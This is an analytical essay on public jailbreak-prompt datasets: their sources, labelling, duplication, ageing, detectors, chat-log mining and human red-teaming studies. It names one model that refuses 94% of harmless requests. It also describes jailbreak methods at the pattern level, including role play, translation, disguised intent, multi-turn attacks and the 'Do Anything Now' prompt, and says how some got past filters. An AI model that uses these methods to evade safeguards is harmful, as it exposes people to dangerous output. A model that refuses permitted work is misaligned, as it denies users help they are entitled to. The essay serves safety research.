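The first two categories make up 80% of the dataset, but they may not account for 80% of the distinct ideas, because the dataset includes every variant of the famous prompts. A prompt that 30 users edited and reposted adds 30 entries to its category.

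One reason to keep the variants is that they can behave quite differently. When Liu and colleagues tested four successive versions of one famous family of prompts, the oldest succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts and the newest in all 200. They attribute this to OpenAI blocking older versions while users wrote new ones. Keeping the variants preserves that history, but if each is counted as a separate prompt, the total reflects copying as much as the range of techniques.

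Rare techniques appear in too few prompts to be ranked reliably. Liu and colleagues ranked their ten patterns by success rate, from 93.5% for prompts that simulate a jailbreak down to 69.0% for prompts that embed the request in a program. Judging from their tables of attempts, 70 of the 78 prompts used character role play, while the highest- and lowest-ranked patterns appeared in only two prompts each and the translation pattern in one. They ran each prompt many times, which gives a good estimate of how well that prompt works but little information about other prompts of the same type, so the ranking could easily change with a few more examples.

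They also inferred that complex jailbreaks are rarer in the real world because they take more knowledge. A translation attack, for instance, requires knowing two languages. The inference is plausible, but it rests on what users of one website chose to post, and that site may have had few bilingual users.

### Who posts jailbreak prompts

Shen and colleagues traced their jailbreak prompts to 803 user accounts, excluding Jailbreak Chat, for which they had no account data. Of these, 632 (78.7%) shared a jailbreak prompt only once, and the researchers concluded that most of the posters were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. If those were all different prompts, these accounts supplied about 250, or 18% of the collection. The most active, a Discord user, posted 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days and moved quickly from GPT-3.5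 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

An account that posted once in these 14 sources may belong to someone who posted often elsewhere, so 78.7% probably overestimates the proportion of people who only ever share one jailbreak. People also don't always write the jailbreaks they post. One person who had published a well-known list told interviewers that most of the examples were other people's work.

That interview was one of 28 that Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) conducted in December 2022 and January 2023 for *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. They approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. Half the participants had a postgraduate degree, including eight with doctorates. Employers included Microsoft, Google and several universities, though one participant handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Twenty-four of the 28 were men. The researchers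 had approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to take part.

Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or because they enjoyed it. Many were also worried about the technology. One wanted the public to see that the safeguards would fail against a clever opponent. Others wanted attention or work. One recalled that about 100,000 people had seen a post in which ChatGPT rewrote a pop song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and another hoped for a job offer.

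These motives probably affect what ends up in a dataset. People who post for fun or attention have reason to prefer a surprising result to a useful one. Some of the participants' challenges were deliberately absurd, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips. Researchers then combine prompts written in this spirit with serious harmful requests, which can produce odd failures. Shen and colleagues describe a persona, written for sexual conversation, that led ChatGPT to decline to write political campaign emails, which it did write when asked plainly. Such a failure is better evidence about the pairing than about the model's safeguards.

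All the participants said they meant no harm, but Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to admit to crimes in an interview. They also included openness and lack of malice in their definition of the activity. Their study is good evidence about enthusiasts who share their work, but almost none about fraudsters who use jailbreaks to make money.

It also describes an earlier and much smaller scene than the datasets do. One participant guessed that the active group on Twitter was a dozen people at most. By the end of 2023, Shen and colleagues had counted 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts. Most of those accounts appear only once in the dataset. The interviews covered the most committed people, so the typical poster's motives are still largely unknown.

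### What never reached the datasets

Some users deliberately keep jailbreaks private. Shen and colleagues found that one group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Across all groups, prompts reached the websites an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. In the comments, Discord users asked others not to share the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. These prompts eventually leaked, but others may not have, and nobody can count those from public posts. Inie and colleagues also learned of an invitation-only Slack group for people who attack models professionally, which none of the three collections includes.

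Failed attempts are missing too, in most cases because no one wrote them down. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no organised way of recording their prompts or the model's answers, though many thought they should. One described spending an hour or two on trial and error without having planned to. A dataset contains, at best, the last prompt from such a session. Without the others, a developer can't tell how many tries a jailbreak took, and so can't judge how hard the model is to break.

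The standard format for sharing prompts is a block of text that anyone can copy and reuse with a new payload. This format also leaves out multi-turn attacks. An attacker who leads the model toward a forbidden topic over ten messages, adapting to each answer, has no such text to share. These attacks could therefore be common in practice and still almost absent from the datasets.

Coverage of chatbots other than ChatGPT was limited. FlowGPT required users to say which model a prompt was for, and 90.0% of its jailbreak prompts targeted GPT-3.5, with another 2.7% for GPT-4. The remaining prompts, about 7%, covered all other models, including Google's PaLM 2 and several based on Meta's Llama. The researchers had searched for Reddit and Discord communities by the name "ChatGPT", so the share of prompts for other models was probably no higher there.

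Shen and colleagues also didn't search whole platforms, including Twitter, which the people Inie and colleagues interviewed relied on heavily. Those people often shared their results as screenshots. The only material Shen and colleagues had from Twitter was an existing dataset of 50 prompts that other researchers had extracted from images on Twitter and Reddit, and none of those prompts was a jailbreak.

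The interviews also bear on Liu and colleagues' claim that their ten patterns cover all existing jailbreak prompts. Inie and colleagues identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques from 28 interviews, most or all of which predate the first prompt in Liu and colleagues' dataset. The two lists divide the subject differently, so the higher count doesn't mean that Liu and colleagues missed 25 techniques, and Inie and colleagues consider the two taxonomies comparable. Still, researchers can use interviews to find techniques that were never posted on a particular website.

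### The languages of the prompts

None of the three papers states in its main text which languages its prompts are in, so readers have to infer it. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues translated jailbreak prompts "from English to Chinese and back to English", so they treated the originals as English. Yu and colleagues required the people who labelled their responses to be fluent in English and mention no other language. One faint hint of other languages is that "de" is among the ten most characteristic words of one large group of prompts in the Shen dataset, which could come from Spanish, French or Portuguese text, or from something unrelated.

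The collection methods made English prompts likely in any case, partly because "Jailbreak" and "Bypass" are English tags. A Korean or Brazilian server could have hundreds of jailbreak prompts and contribute nothing if its members used their own words for them, or if it wasn't among the 20 largest results. The datasets are therefore probably almost all English, but this is a guess, because the languages of the prompts aren't documented. It would be easy to check, since the researchers intended to publish their prompts and software can identify the language of a text. A count would cover only the prompts they found, so it couldn't show how many jailbreaks people were writing in other languages at the time.

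### What happened to the sources

The main source of jailbreak prompts shifted from Reddit and Discord to websites while Shen and colleagues were collecting them. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreak prompts. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. The researchers think users' habits had changed. On sites such as FlowGPT, people could combine a jailbreak prompt with a model and offer them as a ready-made service, while Reddit and Discord became places to advertise these services.

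Part of the shift could come from using a fixed list of sources. One of the six Discord servers has no prompts in the dataset after April 2023, and two others have none after September. If their members moved to new servers, their later prompts were not collected, and the websites' share would have risen even if Discord users as a whole were as active as before. The shift was probably partly real, though, since two of the newest large groups of prompts appeared only on FlowGPT.

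Shen and colleagues took 225 prompts from r/ChatGPTJailbreak, Reddit's main jailbreaking forum, when it was still small. The forum grew for two more years and had over 229,000 users when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb. That was about 17 times as many as Shen and colleagues had recorded.

Its subject matter had also widened. Shortly before the ban, users were trading tips on getting Google's Gemini to alter photographs of women without their consent, according to WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*. The 2023 collections contain text prompts, mostly for ChatGPT, so they can't show how people attack image generators.

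Reddit enforced the ban under a rule against breaking the site or interfering with its normal use, but it's unclear what conduct prompted this. Reddit cited a separate rule against intimate images made without consent when it removed a request and an image that WIRED had pointed out. Some users speculated that the ban was meant to protect Reddit's deals to supply data to AI companies.

Other platforms tightened their rules at about the same time. X (formerly Twitter) announced terms that would forbid jailbreaking from January 15, 2026, and users who broke them could lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb also reported that GitHub was removing repositories and that users from the closed Reddit forum were moving to Discord and decentralised platforms.

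Researchers can no longer repeat the 2023 collections on the live sites, because Jailbreak Chat stopped updating long ago and r/ChatGPTJailbreak is closed. Anyone who wants to know what the original searches missed there has to rely on archived copies. New collections face a harder problem, because people who risk losing an account have more reason to share their prompts in private. Some had already gathered elsewhere, including in a group on the messaging app Telegram that targeted the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to a report by the news site 404 Media linked in Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*. A search for "ChatGPT" on Reddit and Discord would not have found that group.

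## What later checks of these datasets found

Other researchers have since reused and checked the prompts that Shen and colleagues published. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025, *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*) wanted to train a detector, a program that flags jailbreaks among incoming prompts, but found the labels too inaccurate. Many of the supposed jailbreaks had no payload, and many others were written for a single request, so the team re-labelled the prompts.

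### How many prompts were universal jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues began with 3,219 prompts marked as jailbreaks and removed duplicates, which left 2,674. They then sorted these in three batches:

| Batch | Prompts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Role-plays on FlowGPT, found by keyword and excluded | 1,036 | 0 |
| Prompts with stock phrases typical of jailbreaks, then checked by hand | 318 | 223 |
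| Everything else, labelled by hand | 1,320 | 715 |
| Total | 2,674 | 938 |

There were 866 universal jailbreaks without a payload and 72 with one, for a total of 938, although the paper's text gives the total as 900. By either count, about a third of the prompts were universal jailbreaks.

The excluded role-plays were mostly long stories meant to draw sexual content from poorly safeguarded models. They aren't universal jailbreaks, because a user can't easily swap in a different payload. But the team excluded them by keyword, and that filter would also have removed any universal jailbreak that matched.

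The rejected prompts in the last batch included more single-purpose role-plays, harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, harmless or borderline prompts, and instructions for using a prompt. Labelling a harmless prompt as a jailbreak is a mistake under any definition, so the two teams' definitions probably don't explain the whole difference.

These figures aren't an error rate for the 1,405 jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' paper. Piet and colleagues started with more than twice as many prompts and removed 1,036 role-plays from FlowGPT, where the original paper counted only 405 jailbreaks of any kind. They presumably used a larger version of the data.

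### Why high agreement didn't settle the matter

In the original check, three labellers sorted 400 prompts into jailbreaks and ordinary prompts with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925. A later team rejected most of the jailbreaks it examined, but both results can be right.

Suppose a forum user gets around the lemon cake ban with a long story in which a retired baker teaches the recipe to her grandchildren. Three annotators would probably all say yes if asked whether the prompt is meant to get around the model's training, and all say no if asked whether someone could reuse it for a different forbidden request. If they agreed like this on every prompt, kappa would be 1 for both questions, even though their answers to the two questions differ.

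Shen and colleagues defined a jailbreak broadly, as any prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Piet and colleagues needed templates that work with many payloads, and they acknowledge that the original team hadn't built the dataset for detection. A high kappa shows that annotators applied a definition consistently, but it doesn't show that the definition is valid for a particular study.

Even under the original definition, the kappa also doesn't measure how accurate the users' tags were. Shen and colleagues ran the check because users might have tagged ordinary prompts as jailbreaks, but kappa compares the labellers only with each other. If all three labellers had rejected the same 60 of the 200 tagged jailbreaks, kappa would still have been 1, with 30% of the tags wrong. The share of tags the labellers overturned would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't give it alongside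 the kappa.

The later labels need the same scrutiny. Piet and colleagues' account of their re-labelling includes no agreement figure, and other annotators might have classified different prompts as "borderline".

### Forbidden questions that weren't forbidden

Chouldechova and colleagues audited 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to compare jailbreak methods, ten for each of 16 categories based on five companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of these requests succeeded without any jailbreak. In some categories, between 80% and 94% did.

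Reading the requests suggested that they weren't harmful, rather than that the models were very unsafe. In the adult-content category, for example, one asked for tips on using dating apps and another asked how subscription websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activity would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were not violations. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban. With only one clear violation in the category, that result is weak evidence of how well the models enforced the ban.

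The questions that Shen and colleagues used show a similar pattern. These are some of their results for GPT-3.5:

| Topic | ASR without a jailbreak | Average ASR with a jailbreak | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | −7.1 |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% | −0.1 |
| Pornography | 76.7% | 83.8% | +7.1 |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | +46.4 |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | +55.3 |
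| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | +62.5 |

Shen and colleagues averaged results over six models and called political lobbying, legal opinion and pornography the topics most vulnerable to jailbreaking. On GPT-3.5, though, the jailbreaks added little or nothing on those topics, because the model usually answered the questions without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks made the biggest difference on fraud.

These problems arise partly because researchers often have a language model write the questions, as Shen and colleagues did. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that questions written this way tend to be repetitive, unanswerable or not really forbidden. One question in Shen and colleagues' set asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. GPT-4 readily answered a question in another set about cannabis edibles, which are legal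 in many places. People make such mistakes too. One dataset outside the model-written group includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which no model should have learned.

Harmless questions in a dataset raise the attack success rate (ASR) because the model answers them with or without a jailbreak. Unanswerable questions lower the ASR if the judge requires a useful answer, but can raise it if the judge accepts any response other than a refusal.

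Souly and colleagues built a replacement benchmark with 313 requests, about 10% of them from Shen and colleagues' set and another 10% from AdvBench. They kept only distinct requests that the major companies' latest models refused and for which a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. These rules make responses easier to grade but narrow what the benchmark measures. The refusal rule leaves out requests that models wrongly answer without a jailbreak, which are real safety failures. The one-hour rule also excludes requests for specialist knowledge that would be hard to find elsewhere, which may include the most dangerous kind.

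The same team compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that searched for refusal phrases scored responses an average of 0.48 higher than people did, partly because jailbreaks often made the models' answers worse as well as less guarded. This drop in quality matters less for newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks and found an average loss in benchmark performance of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6.

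### Duplicate requests

Souly and colleagues also found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests are for the same thing, instructions for making a bomb. Duplicates give some requests extra weight. A model that answered all 24 and refused everything else would have an ASR of 4.6%. Merging the 24 into one would lower that model's ASR to 1 in 497, or 0.2%.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured duplication more systematically by scoring the similarity of every pair of requests in a dataset. They counted a request as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other request exceeded a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench consisted of duplicates. At 0.85, only about 11% of its requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench, another popular set of harmful requests,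 had fewer duplicates: 16% at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in its comparison sample.

The comparison with school mathematics problems slightly exaggerates how repetitive AdvBench is. AdvBench's requests are mostly short commands with similar wording, so two requests about different crimes may get a high similarity score. The mathematics problems have more varied details, such as names and numbers. But the high rate at the strict threshold and the 24 bomb requests leave little doubt that AdvBench has fewer distinct requests than its size suggests.

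Golchin and Wetter expect duplicates to make models look safer than they are. Duplicates have this effect when a model refuses the repeated request, but they can also make a model look less safe than it is, as in the bomb example.

### How the forum prompts aged

Even a correctly labelled jailbreak can stop working. Shen and colleagues tested their prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023:

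| Version | ASR without a jailbreak | 55 prompts from the largest clusters | 129 other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

On the November version, 39 (70.9%) of the 55 prompts from the largest clusters had an attack success rate below 10%. Asking the question plainly worked about four times as often as adding one of the 55 prompts.

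The model hadn't become much stricter about the questions themselves, since the rate without a jailbreak barely changed. The November version still refused when the researchers combined the failed prompts with harmless questions such as 1 + 1, so they suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreak prompts. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back raised the average ASR from 10.3% to 34.4%, which suggests that the safeguard depended partly on their exact wording. Much of the fall since June therefore reflects how well OpenAI's system recognised known prompts, and is weaker evidence that the model could resist the techniques behind them.

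The safeguard also failed to stop some less popular prompts. Three of the 129 still succeeded more than 80% of the time, so a researcher who tested only famous jailbreaks would have overestimated the new version's safety.

Souly and colleagues soon had the same problem with ageing jailbreaks. They chose 17 jailbreak methods, some of them from Jailbreak Chat, and found that few worked on the versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 they tested. They added a model whose makers had removed its safety training so that they would have enough harmful responses to compare judges.

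### A detector that fell behind

Detectors also miss more jailbreaks over time, because people write new ones. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on a month of prompts from early 2023 and tested it on prompts from the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

That rise depends partly on a simulation. About 900 of the dataset's 3,900 jailbreaks are the re-labelled forum prompts, which have real dates. The other 3,000 are repeated draws from 76 templates on Jailbreak Chat. The researchers used 188 archived copies of the site to estimate each template's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) on each day. They then drew ten templates a day, assuming that novices and experienced users each make half of the draws on average. Simulated novices pick templates in proportion to their net votes, and simulated experienced users pick them in proportion to how fast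 those votes are rising.

Suppose template A has 300 votes and is gaining none, while template B has 100 and is gaining ten a day. A novice picks A 75% of the time, and an experienced user always picks B. If the two kinds of user are equally likely, A has a 37.5% chance of being picked and B has a 62.5% chance.

This is a reasonable guess at how jailbreaks spread, but nobody observed people using them in these proportions. The 5.5% is also less certain than the size of the dataset suggests, because each template appears about 39 times on average, with different payloads. An average four-week period contains about 360 jailbreaks, and 5.5% of those is about 20, so one popular template that the detector missed could account for the whole figure.

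The drift was slow enough for the detector to keep up by retraining each week on its own predictions. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the version trained only once. The detector did much worse on two automated attack methods that were not in the dataset of forum prompts. Among the attacks that drew harmful responses, it caught only 10% from one method and 14% from the other.

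### The 2023 prompts on newer models

Some old forum prompts still work on much newer models. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, includes a test of 300 prompts that combine templates from Shen and colleagues' collection with requests adapted from HarmBench. A classifier decides whether each response is a refusal, and the attack success rate (ASR) in the table is the share of responses that are not. The last column comes from a separate test of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks.

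| Model | ASR with forum templates | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3% | 99.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 41.0% | 100.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 14.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B, without reasoning | 12.3% | 99.3% |
| K2-V2 70B | 0.0% | 5.7% |

Gemma 3 failed to refuse most of the prompts, although Google released it in 2025, more than a year after these templates became public. K2-V2 refused all of them, but it also refused 94% of the harmless requests in the other test, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen 3 was more than three times as likely to comply when it reasoned before answering, so its attack success rate (ASR) is ambiguous unless the researcher states whether the model reasoned first.

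These are mid-sized open models, and the strongest commercial models of 2026 may behave differently. The Olmo developers also used this test to guide their work during training, so the Olmo score isn't fully independent.

Researchers continue to use the 2023 prompts for other purposes. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses them to test whether a new form of safety training worked. *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for evaluating jailbreak attacks, includes them in its dataset of attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (November 2026) uses twelve families of attacks, including jailbreaks collected in the wild, to test detectors that read a model's internal activity. The researchers found that the prompts in another of the families all carried the same underlying request, so they built a version with 850 different requests. Of these, 520 came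 from AdvBench and included its duplicates.

### What public exposure does to a score

Once a dataset is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. A model that then passes on its prompts may have become safer in general or may only have learned to recognise them, though a failure still shows a real weakness.

*SoK* (2026) reports an experiment to separate these explanations. The researchers trained two older models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, directly on HarmBench. The models' average ASR fell by 27.9% on HarmBench and by 26.1% on a new set of requests they were very unlikely to have seen. If the models had only memorised the benchmark, the second drop should have been much smaller. Both models also remained well behind the latest ones, so the researchers attribute most of the recent progress to better training and testing, not to leaked benchmarks.

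The paper wrongly describes both models as older than HarmBench. HarmBench appeared in February 2024 and Qwen2.5 that September, so Qwen2.5's training data could already have included some of HarmBench. The experiment also tests exposure to harmful requests rather than to forum templates, whose more distinctive wording may make them easier to memorise.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrail models, separate programs that screen prompts for danger, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 prompts written for the study. The public datasets apparently included Shen and colleagues' collection. Qwen3Guard-8B performed best on the public prompts, with 91.0% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.

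The researchers suspect that the guardrail overfitted to public benchmarks and may have seen them in training. However, the public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid the harm in context, which would make them harder even for a guardrail that had seen neither set. Testing with new prompts that are openly harmful would help separate the effects of exposure and difficulty.

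## What chat logs and recruited participants add

Researchers can also study jailbreak prompts that nobody posted online, either by searching a chatbot's logs for users' private attempts or by recruiting people to attack a model. Both methods avoid some of the selection bias in datasets collected from forums, but each introduces other selection biases.

### Public chat logs

AI companies hold the largest chat logs and mostly keep them private. Two academic teams collected their own by offering free chatbots to anyone who let them publish the conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains another million, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from April 2023 to April 2024.

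Unlike a forum, a chat log shows how often people use each prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of ones circulating online, and they counted the uses and users of the seven most prominent. Of these, the "Do Anything Now" prompt had the most users, 531, and appeared 2,337 times. A prompt for sexual content had only 211 users but appeared 3,903 times, or about 18 times per user. A forum-sourced dataset might well contain both prompts, but it couldn't show that a small group used the second so often.

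The success rates are harder to interpret. The team counted a response as a success if either of two automatic filters flagged it as toxic. By that measure, the success rate was 61.8% for the sexual prompt and 15.8% for "Do Anything Now". A calm explanation of how to commit a crime might not trigger either filter, so part of the gap may reflect differences in what people asked for.

### How WildTeaming found 5,700 clusters of tactics

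Exact copies are the easiest jailbreaks to find in a log. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) looked for jailbreaks that weren't exact copies. They took single-turn conversations from both logs that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged. To remove plain harmful requests, they ran the prompts on a model with light safety training and kept those whose answers a classifier labelled harmful. This left about 16,850 prompts.

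The researchers read roughly 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through the whole set, separated each payload from the wording around it, and labelled the tactics, adding new ones where the list fell short. This produced 105,438 labels, which the team merged into 5,688 clusters. They also analysed earlier collections:

| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Distinct clusters |
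|---|---|---|---|
| The two chat logs | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 |
| Forum prompts from Shen and colleagues | 666 | 6.57 | 510 |
| Three automated attacks, each | 398–400 | 3.93–4.68 | 118–162 |

The logs contain the richest set of tactics in total, as Jiang and colleagues concluded, but the log sample was 25 times as large as the forum sample. The forum data yielded more clusters per prompt, 0.77 against 0.34. That comparison is unfair to the logs, because as a sample grows, each extra prompt is more likely to repeat a tactic already found. A fairer comparison would count the clusters in 666 randomly drawn logged prompts, to match the size of the forum sample.

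The total also partly reflects the method. The clusters include small differences in style and format, and their number depends on how similar two labels had to be for the team to merge them.

LMSYS-Chat-1M had 2,526 clusters of tactics and WildChat had 3,903, but if the merging worked the same way each time, only about 740 appeared in both. A third log might therefore add many more tactics, or the overlap might look small because GPT-4 often described the same tactic in different words.

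A training experiment gives better evidence that the logs cover things the forums miss. Jiang and colleagues used the mined tactics to generate safety training data, then trained several versions of Llama 2 7B, an older open model:

| Safety data added in training | ASR, forum prompts | ASR, attacks built from log tactics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Earlier public data, including forum prompts | 27.3% | 67.7% |
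| Data built from log tactics | 14.0% | 1.7% |

Training on tactics from chat logs protected the model against forum prompts, but training on data that included forum prompts barely helped against the chat-log tactics. This comparison is confounded because the attacks in the last column came from the same generator as the log-based training data, and the two training sets differed in much besides the source of their tactics.

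### What the filters miss

WildTeaming drew its jailbreak prompts only from conversations that OpenAI's filter had flagged. Zheng and colleagues found many harmful conversations that this filter had missed, so the data may lack the best-disguised attempts. WildTeaming then kept only the prompts that worked on one weakly protected model. It also skipped conversations with more than one turn, which make up about 41% of WildChat.

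*JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a visual tool for searching chat logs by hand, including long conversations. The tool is meant to find prompts that malicious users keep private, since public discussion of jailbreaks was becoming more covert. An analyst first filters for conversations with harmful responses. The tool then plots these alongside 666 published jailbreak prompts and shows how closely each message resembles those prompts.

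An analyst can use this display to look for unfamiliar prompts, but searching by similarity to known attacks most easily finds more attacks of the same kind. The first filter also depends on automatic moderation. Jin and colleagues evaluated the tool with two case studies and expert interviews, which can't measure how many private jailbreaks the logs contain.

The definition of a jailbreak matters even more in the largest study of this kind. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined six public datasets into 2.2 million conversations. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if a classifier rated the user's messages toxic, and as a success if the classifier also rated the model's replies toxic. This gave 110,229 attempts, of which 36,288 succeeded.

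That definition would miss a user who politely tricks the model into revealing a forbidden recipe. It would also count an exchange as a jailbreak if a user swore at the model over a bad cake recipe and the model swore back.

Creo and colleagues compared jailbreaks with normal conversations on 12 measures of complexity, such as vocabulary and readability, and found almost no difference. On average, a value drawn from one group exceeded a value from the other about 51% of the time. They inferred that human-written jailbreaks have a practical limit on their complexity. This evidence is weak because the most carefully disguised jailbreaks would mostly have been counted as normal conversations.

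### Who uses a free public chatbot

The people in these logs are not typical chatbot users. Zheng and colleagues describe their users as mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. Zhao and colleagues think most of their users had links to the IT community, and warn that anonymity may have attracted people with more toxic requests. People had also shared the link to Zhao and colleagues' chatbot on several Reddit forums, so the logs and the forum-sourced datasets probably overlap in people as well as prompts.

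WildChat users did not need an account, so little is known about them. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that some may have had low incomes, lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or come specifically for explicit content. Researchers usually count each IP address as one user, which *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes as far less reliable than using the logins available in Microsoft's private data. By this count, the larger WildChat collection has over 2.6 million users. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), nearly 95% of them had only one conversation, and only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

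Both services required users to consent to publication, and WildChat asked for consent twice. Someone planning a fraud would have good reason to close the page at that point, so the logs may be no better than forums as a source of prompts from serious criminals.

More recent logs are less useful for studying jailbreaks. The largest public release of WildChat runs to July 2025 but excludes conversations flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). This exclusion removes most of what the earlier studies searched for.

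The logs cover more languages than the forum collections appear to. In WildChat, English accounts for 53% of the turns, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, English accounts for 78%. These figures describe all turns, and jailbreak attempts could have a different mix of languages.

Some sources combine features of forum posts and chat logs. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) contains 609 Korean prompts built from conversations that users had with a social chatbot and then posted on a Korean site similar to Reddit. The posts preserve the dialogue as well as the wording of the jailbreak attempt, but users still chose which conversations to share.

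### An experiment with 92 people

Recruiting participants lets researchers see failed jailbreak attempts as well as successful ones. Yu and colleagues, who collected the 448 forum prompts discussed earlier, also watched 92 people write their own. They recruited participants through social media and word of mouth and gave each a $15 gift card. All of the participants had used ChatGPT before.

Participants rated their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers chose 46 novices (1 to 5) and 46 experts (6 to 10), then split each set into two groups of 23, only one of which could use ChatGPT to help write prompts.

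The researchers asked all participants to get GPT-3.5 to produce a fake news story in as much detail as possible. They explained what a jailbreak prompt is but showed no examples, to avoid influencing what people wrote. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted. Annotators graded the responses on the same four levels as in the forum tests.

Experts did better, both on their best response and on the total across all attempts. Some novices never got past a refusal, but many people without expertise succeeded. The researchers concluded that ordinary users can write working jailbreaks.

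AI help made no statistically significant difference to participants' best scores. With only 46 people on each side, that is weak evidence that it doesn't help. (The paper's p-value of 0.116 also doesn't match its test statistic, −1.44, which implies about 0.15. Neither is below the threshold of 0.1 that the researchers set.)

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the fake story, as did 11 of the experts. All of these attempts failed. Most experts imitated existing jailbreak prompts, often reusing their keywords. The novices' prompts were more varied, perhaps because they knew fewer examples to copy.

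Novices also came up with a pattern missing from the forum codebook. It belongs to the "disguised intent" category, which contained only 10 of the 448 forum prompts. Everyone who tried the new pattern got at least one detailed answer, though the paper doesn't report how many people did.

Forum users tend to share reusable templates, which may explain why this category was so rare there. A participant, by contrast, only needs an excuse that fits one request. The ten forum prompts in the category were short, averaging 40 words compared with 293 for the whole collection, and someone who can make up a short excuse on the spot has little reason to post one or search for one.

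The experiment also preserved failed attempts, which a forum would have lost. Yu and colleagues later used 766 failed prompts from the sessions, more than eight per participant, to test an automated attack.

Participants attempted only one task, which limits how far these results generalise. The task involved misinformation, an unusually easy topic: in the team's own tests of forum prompts, it had the highest success rate of six topics for every category of jailbreak. The sample was young, with 64% aged 18 to 25 and nobody over 45. Participants rated their own expertise, and few gave themselves 8 or more, so the "experts" may have been closer to keen amateurs than to the people Inie and colleagues interviewed.

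### Professional attackers

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues found that professional testers did far better than automated attacks. The data company Scale AI deployed the testers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before their release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees.

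The testers tried to get defended versions of Llama 3 8B to comply with 240 harmful requests. Up to three people attempted each request, with 30 minutes each, and reviewers checked the apparent successes. On three open defenses, people succeeded on 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9% of requests. At least one of six automated attacks succeeded on 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3% of requests against the same defenses. The gap ranged from about 20 to 65 percentage points.

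People had several turns of conversation, while the automated attacks had to work in one. The experiment can't separate the advantage of being human from that of having more turns, and Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two rates. Still, the experiment shows how much a test can miss if it uses only single prompts, the standard format on forums.

The testers struggled to recover dangerous biological knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. Their expertise in jailbreaking didn't replace knowledge of the subject, and a biologist might have done better. Even with no time limit per question, the testers succeeded on 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the combined automated attacks.

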